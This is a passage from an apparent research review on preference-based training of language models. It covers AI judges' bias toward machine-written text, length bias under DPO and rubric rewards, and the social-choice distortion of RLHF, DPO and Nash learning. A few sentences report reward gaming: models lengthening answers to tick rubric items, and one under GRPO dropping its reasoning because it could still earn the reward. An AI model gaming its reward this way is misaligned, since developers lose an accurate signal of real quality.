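Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section, such as the abstract or the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges. When a judge saw the original and the replacement together, in both orders, it preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models. The team then had GPT-5.6 prepare a rubric for each missing section, and the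 machine's version scored higher under these rubrics every time.

Length can't explain much of this result. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the replacements in early tests were two or three times as long as the originals, but in the main task writers had to stay within about 15% of the original length.

The rubrics were part of the problem. They mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention, so they rewarded summarizing the whole paper. Human authors lost points because they deliberately leave most of that out of an introduction.

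Li and colleagues fixed this by changing the instructions for writing rubrics. In each round, a language model revised the instructions to favour the expert's text, using cases where the rubrics had scored the machine's text higher. On papers not used for the revisions, the expert's average score went from 4.2 points below the machine's to 2.8 above. The new rubrics gave credit for selecting material and keeping to the purpose of the section.

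This method assumes that the expert's text is better, but the team didn't check this with human readers who didn't know who wrote each text. The assumption isn't always true, so a judge that prefers machine-written text may be right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written reviews of academic papers with unusually good human ones. An AI judge preferred the AI reviews in most cases, and so did former journal editors who didn't know which were which, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

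There is some evidence that the revised rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text. Li and colleagues used them to train Qwen3.5-27B. In a blind test on their own papers, they preferred its sections to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18, and in a similar test on stories, they preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. The samples were small and the judges had designed the method, but they were well placed to know what their own papers needed.

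The choice of judge still mattered after the rubrics had improved. When several judges used the same rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, most scored the human text higher, but Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest judge, still scored the machine's text higher in both. All the judges favoured the human text for sections of academic papers. A better rubric can therefore correct a judge's preference on one kind of writing and fail to do so on another.

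### How long the answers become

Training with DPO often makes answers longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured increases of 10% to 40%. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO's answers were longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, so the policy was doing more than copying the length of the preferred answers.

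Length bias in DPO comes partly from its implicit reward, which adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the total rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 4 for a 400-token one, before multiplying by $\beta$. Long answers therefore have more influence on training.

KTO and BCO use the same sum, so changing to a pointwise loss doesn't remove this cause. Dividing the sum by length removes it, even in a pairwise loss. *SimPO* (2024) found that this division shortened answers by up to 25% in most cases and consistently raised win rates.

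Measurements of KTO's effect on length are mixed. In its original tests, KTO kept answers at about the same length when developers skipped imitation training, while DPO made them much longer. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) gives figures from the SimPO experiments that show a smaller difference for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. KTO's answers were 6% shorter than DPO's, but two pairwise methods, IPO and ORPO, produced answers 8.5% and 10% shorter than DPO's. Across all the models in those experiments, no method consistently produced the longest or shortest answers. Dropping the score difference therefore seems to have no reliable effect on length.

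The results for rubrics vary even more.

| Training | Length before | Length after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues | 2,086 characters | 5,778 characters | +177% |
| Health-SCORE, general health criteria | 683 tokens | 364 tokens | −47% |
| Health-SCORE, human-written rubrics | 683 tokens | 425 tokens | −38% |
| Autorubric, instruction following | 1,097 tokens | 733 tokens | −33% |

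The first increase fits the rubrics described earlier, which put most of their weight on things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers met more of those criteria, but length had almost no relation to whether an answer avoided the listed faults. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also reports a large increase in the length of research plans. It suggests that this happened because a longer plan is more likely to cover each item on the list and because AI judges prefer longer text anyway. In response, the team strictly limited the length of the final plan but let the model reason for as long as it needed beforehand.

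The other rows of the table show that rubric training can also shorten answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) measured length specifically to check for padding and found a decrease, but warns that shorter answers can still contain other shortcuts. Its results are for health questions, as are those of Mahmoud and colleagues, so the subject alone can't explain why answers grew longer in their study. The drop in *Autorubric* (2026) is weaker evidence, because it comes from 81 test prompts and length showed no clear trend during training.

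Developers can control length directly, which makes the effect of the rubrics harder to isolate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew without limit when the team removed a length penalty and stayed stable when they kept it. Under ordinary GRPO on the same task, answers shrank almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning.

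### Which biases depend on the question

Whether raters compare answers or score them one at a time matters most when two answers are nearly equal. In a comparison, a confident tone or a few extra sentences can then decide the winner, while a coarse score can record a tie. Scores for single answers are more vulnerable to circumstances unrelated to the answer. A model can learn to say goodbye because people leave hearts at the end of a conversation, or to write at length because lenient raters happened to score the long answers. Having the same person compare two answers to the same prompt removes most of these effects. Rubrics that mostly list things to include add a bias towards coverage, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

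A preference for warmth, agreement or polished machine prose comes from the judge. Meta's users rewarded warmth when they marked single responses, and AI judges favoured machine-written text in comparisons and even more strongly under a standard rubric. To reduce such preferences, developers have to use a different judge or correct for the current one's biases. It is less certain how much the choice between comparisons and scores would matter after training, since none of these studies trained matched policies, one on a judge's comparisons and the other on the same judge's scores, and then measured how much each flattered its users.

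## Whether the alternatives serve people who disagree

A majority's mild preference can outweigh a minority's strong one when developers train a model on comparisons. Suppose 70% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.42 for A and 0.65 for B, so B is better on average if everyone gets the same answer. Giving each group its favourite would raise the average to 0.72, but this would require identifying which group each user belongs to.

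Suppose also that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own values $u$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big)$$

The *sharpness* $s$ sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With $s = 10$, people in the majority choose A 73% of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so A wins about 51% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A slightly higher, and RLHF without a KL penalty then always gives A, although ratings on a common scale would favour B. Nash learning also always gives A, because A wins more than half of its comparisons with B, the only other answer.

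Comparisons hide how strongly the minority feels because the chance of choosing an answer levels off as the difference in value grows. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing A only about twice as far from 50%. More data doesn't help, because A would also win 51% of comparisons if everyone valued it about 0.005 more than B, in which case A would be the better answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that win rates can't reliably show which of two answers has the higher average value unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in value.

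### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called *distortion*:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\text{highest average value of any allowed policy}}{\text{average value of the trained policy}}$$

A policy is allowed if its KL divergence from the reference model is within a fixed limit. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the two-group example, the ratio is 0.65/0.42, or about 1.5, but distortion is the largest ratio any population could produce.

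If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about half the sharpness when $s$ is large. At $s = 10$, it is 5. To see why, suppose 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits people evenly. The special answer has five times the average value of any other, but the comparisons give no clue which answer it is. With many answers to choose from, a method can only guess, and it will usually guess wrong.

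If each person makes several comparisons, a method that tracks who made each one might find the special answer. The bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, because neither favours an answer that loses to all the others.

Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half the time against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average value. Write $U_{\text{Nash}}$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ for the two policies' average values. Gölz and colleagues replace the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines that bound it, which gives

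$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi_{\text{Nash}} \succ \pi_{\text{best}}) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{s}{4}\,U_{\text{Nash}} - \big(\sigma(s) - \tfrac12\big)\,U_{\text{best}}$$

Rearranging gives $U_{\text{best}}/U_{\text{Nash}} \le D(s)$. This bound holds for any reference model, KL limit or mix of comparisons if training finds the equilibrium, which practical versions only approximate.

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about $s$ when $s$ is large, and never more than $D(s)^2$. RLHF does worse because its fitted scores rank answers by how often they beat an answer drawn at random from the data, a rule that voting theorists call the *Borda count*. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the mix of answers in the data can therefore decide the result. In its example, one group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and another group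 of the same size values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, but raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% makes DPO prefer the first.

Another of their examples shows a problem that Nash learning would share with DPO. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value them at 0, 1 and 4 respectively, and the rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average value, but DPO and Nash learning both favour it because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others.

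### Why the KL penalty can make RLHF much worse

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with the sharpness $s$. The table gives a version of the proof's example where $s = 10$ and the majority is 9,998 of every 10,000 people.

| Answer | Value to majority | Value to minority | Average value | Wins per 10,000 comparisons with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
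| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 2.5 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve Z. RLHF gives Z the highest score and, without a KL limit, correctly chooses it.

Suppose the reference model writes X and Y equally often and never writes Z. The KL limit then rules out Z, so the policy can write only X or Y. People prefer X to Y 73% of the time, but the data contain too few of these comparisons to affect the scores much. Y scores slightly higher because it does slightly better against Z. If the limit is loose enough for the policy to settle on one answer, RLHF trains it to write Y almost every time, although X is worth 500 times as much on average. Nash learning compares X with Y directly and trains the policy to write X.

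DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even at a fixed sharpness, if developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing each independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model writes. When the two match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. When they differ, it grows roughly as $s \times B$ in a representative case, where $B$ is an upper bound on the log of how many times more common an answer can be in one than in the other. These results are for a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores.

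The mismatch was probably small in OpenAI's original pipeline, where most of the compared answers came from the model that later served as the reference. It is probably larger when developers run DPO on public datasets of answers from other models.

All these bounds describe the worst possible population, so ordinary losses may be much smaller. They also assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that can give any mix of answers to a prompt. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and Nash learning's guarantee is 2.34. At that value of $s$, A wins only 43% of comparisons in the two-group example, so both RLHF and Nash learning would correctly favour B. They would wrongly favour A only if $s$ were above about 9.

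Maximizing average value may also be the wrong goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about fairness may prefer the first.

### What ratings add, and what scales hide

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need *cardinal* feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another, because *ordinal* feedback records only which is better. If one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers, the second model wins two comparisons out of three, even though the medical fix matters more. They prove that no method using only ordinal feedback can always find the model a developer would prefer.

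Researchers asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers didn't actually pay, and they reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. The researchers then trained a model so that the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards would match the stated amount. This method keeps the paired data and the score difference, and adds only the size of the preference.

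In one experiment, labelers priced individual answers and also said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed on three prompts. Training on the prices favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. When the team trained Mistral 7B on the full dataset, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often. Training on prices did better on pairs where the labelers would have paid more, and worse on matters of style.

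This supports measuring intensity, but mainly for weighing improvements, rather than people, against each other. Whitfill and Slocum say they aren't trying to combine different people's preferences. They also divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so a person who cares strongly about everything counts no more than one who hardly cares.

Such rescaling is the usual remedy when people use scales differently, but it can erase the intensity that ratings were supposed to capture. The table shows the two-group example under four ways of collecting or adjusting ratings.

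| Method | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on a common scale | 0.42 | 0.65 | B |
| Average after stretching each person's two ratings to 0 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| Share marking the answer good, if "good" means above 0.55 | 70% | 30% | A |
| Share marking the answer good, if "good" means above 0.4 | 70% | 100% | B |

Good-or-bad marks, which KTO and BCO use, can therefore help the minority or leave out its preference, depending on where people draw the line between good and bad. Unadjusted ratings can instead give the minority too much weight. If the minority valued A at 0.45 and B at 0.55, but rated them 0 and 1 because they like the ends of the scale, A would be the better answer but the ratings would favour B. Subtracting one rating from the other wouldn't correct this exaggeration.

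Asking people whether an answer is slightly or significantly better has the same difficulty. Afsharrad and colleagues ask whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. If 70% of people slightly prefer A and 30% significantly prefer B, A wins by 0.7 to 0.6 when strong preferences count double, but B wins by 0.9 to 0.7 when they count triple.

### Finding intensity in comparisons

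Developers can learn how strongly people prefer an answer from comparisons if they know more about who made them. Shirali and colleagues prove that developers can't identify the answer with the highest average value from anonymous comparisons unless they have a panel representing every type of user. If panel members choose independently by the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that they all choose A rather than all choosing B are $e$ raised to the sum of each member's difference in value between A and B, multiplied by the sharpness.

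For a panel of seven people from the majority and three from the minority, the sum is $7 \times 1 - 3 \times 10 = -23$, so nearly every unanimous verdict favours B. But only about one such panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, a loss that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every panel whose members disagree. In a test with three simulated types of user who preferred responses of different lengths, training Llama-3-8B with DPO on unanimous verdicts raised its agreement with the true average preference from 67.4% to 71.7%.

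Response time is easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. Under this model, the minority in the two-group example would decide 4.6 times as fast as the majority. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

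The method also worked on real data from people making trade-offs over time, while an estimate from the choices alone remained biased. It hasn't been tested this way on chatbot answers, because standard preference datasets don't record response times. The main version assumes that everyone has the same threshold for deciding. If some people are slower because they are more cautious, the method may treat their slowness as indifference, much as a rating can make exaggeration look like strong feeling.

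### Evidence from people who disagree

Political surveys provide a test with real groups, though not with chatbot answers. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center question asking 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the four replies, then calculated which reply would win simulated comparisons. The Borda count ranked the third reply highest, although it was no group's favourite. The reply with the highest average value was "not at all likely".

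Across 1,519 survey questions, changing how often each reply appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% and the top reply for 9%. The differences between groups are real, but the researchers inferred how strong each group's preferences were from how many people gave each reply.

People also disagree when they rate AI output directly. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 participants rated chatbot answers on five-point scales, and raters of the same answer differed by at least one point in 85.3% of cases. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 responses from raters in 30 demographic groups about 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Ratings can record such differences, but averaging them still leaves one score per answer.

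Disagreement in comparisons is harder to interpret. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether split choices reflect lasting differences between people or a forced choice that hides other judgements, such as a tie. Repeated judgements of the same answers could help distinguish the two. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a multilingual set of comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

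That project also found that language models tend to write similar answers to the same prompt, so people with unusual preferences may never see one they like. The team therefore generated deliberately different answers, which made varied preferences easier to learn. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons wouldn't solve this problem, because people can't express a preference for an answer they haven't seen.
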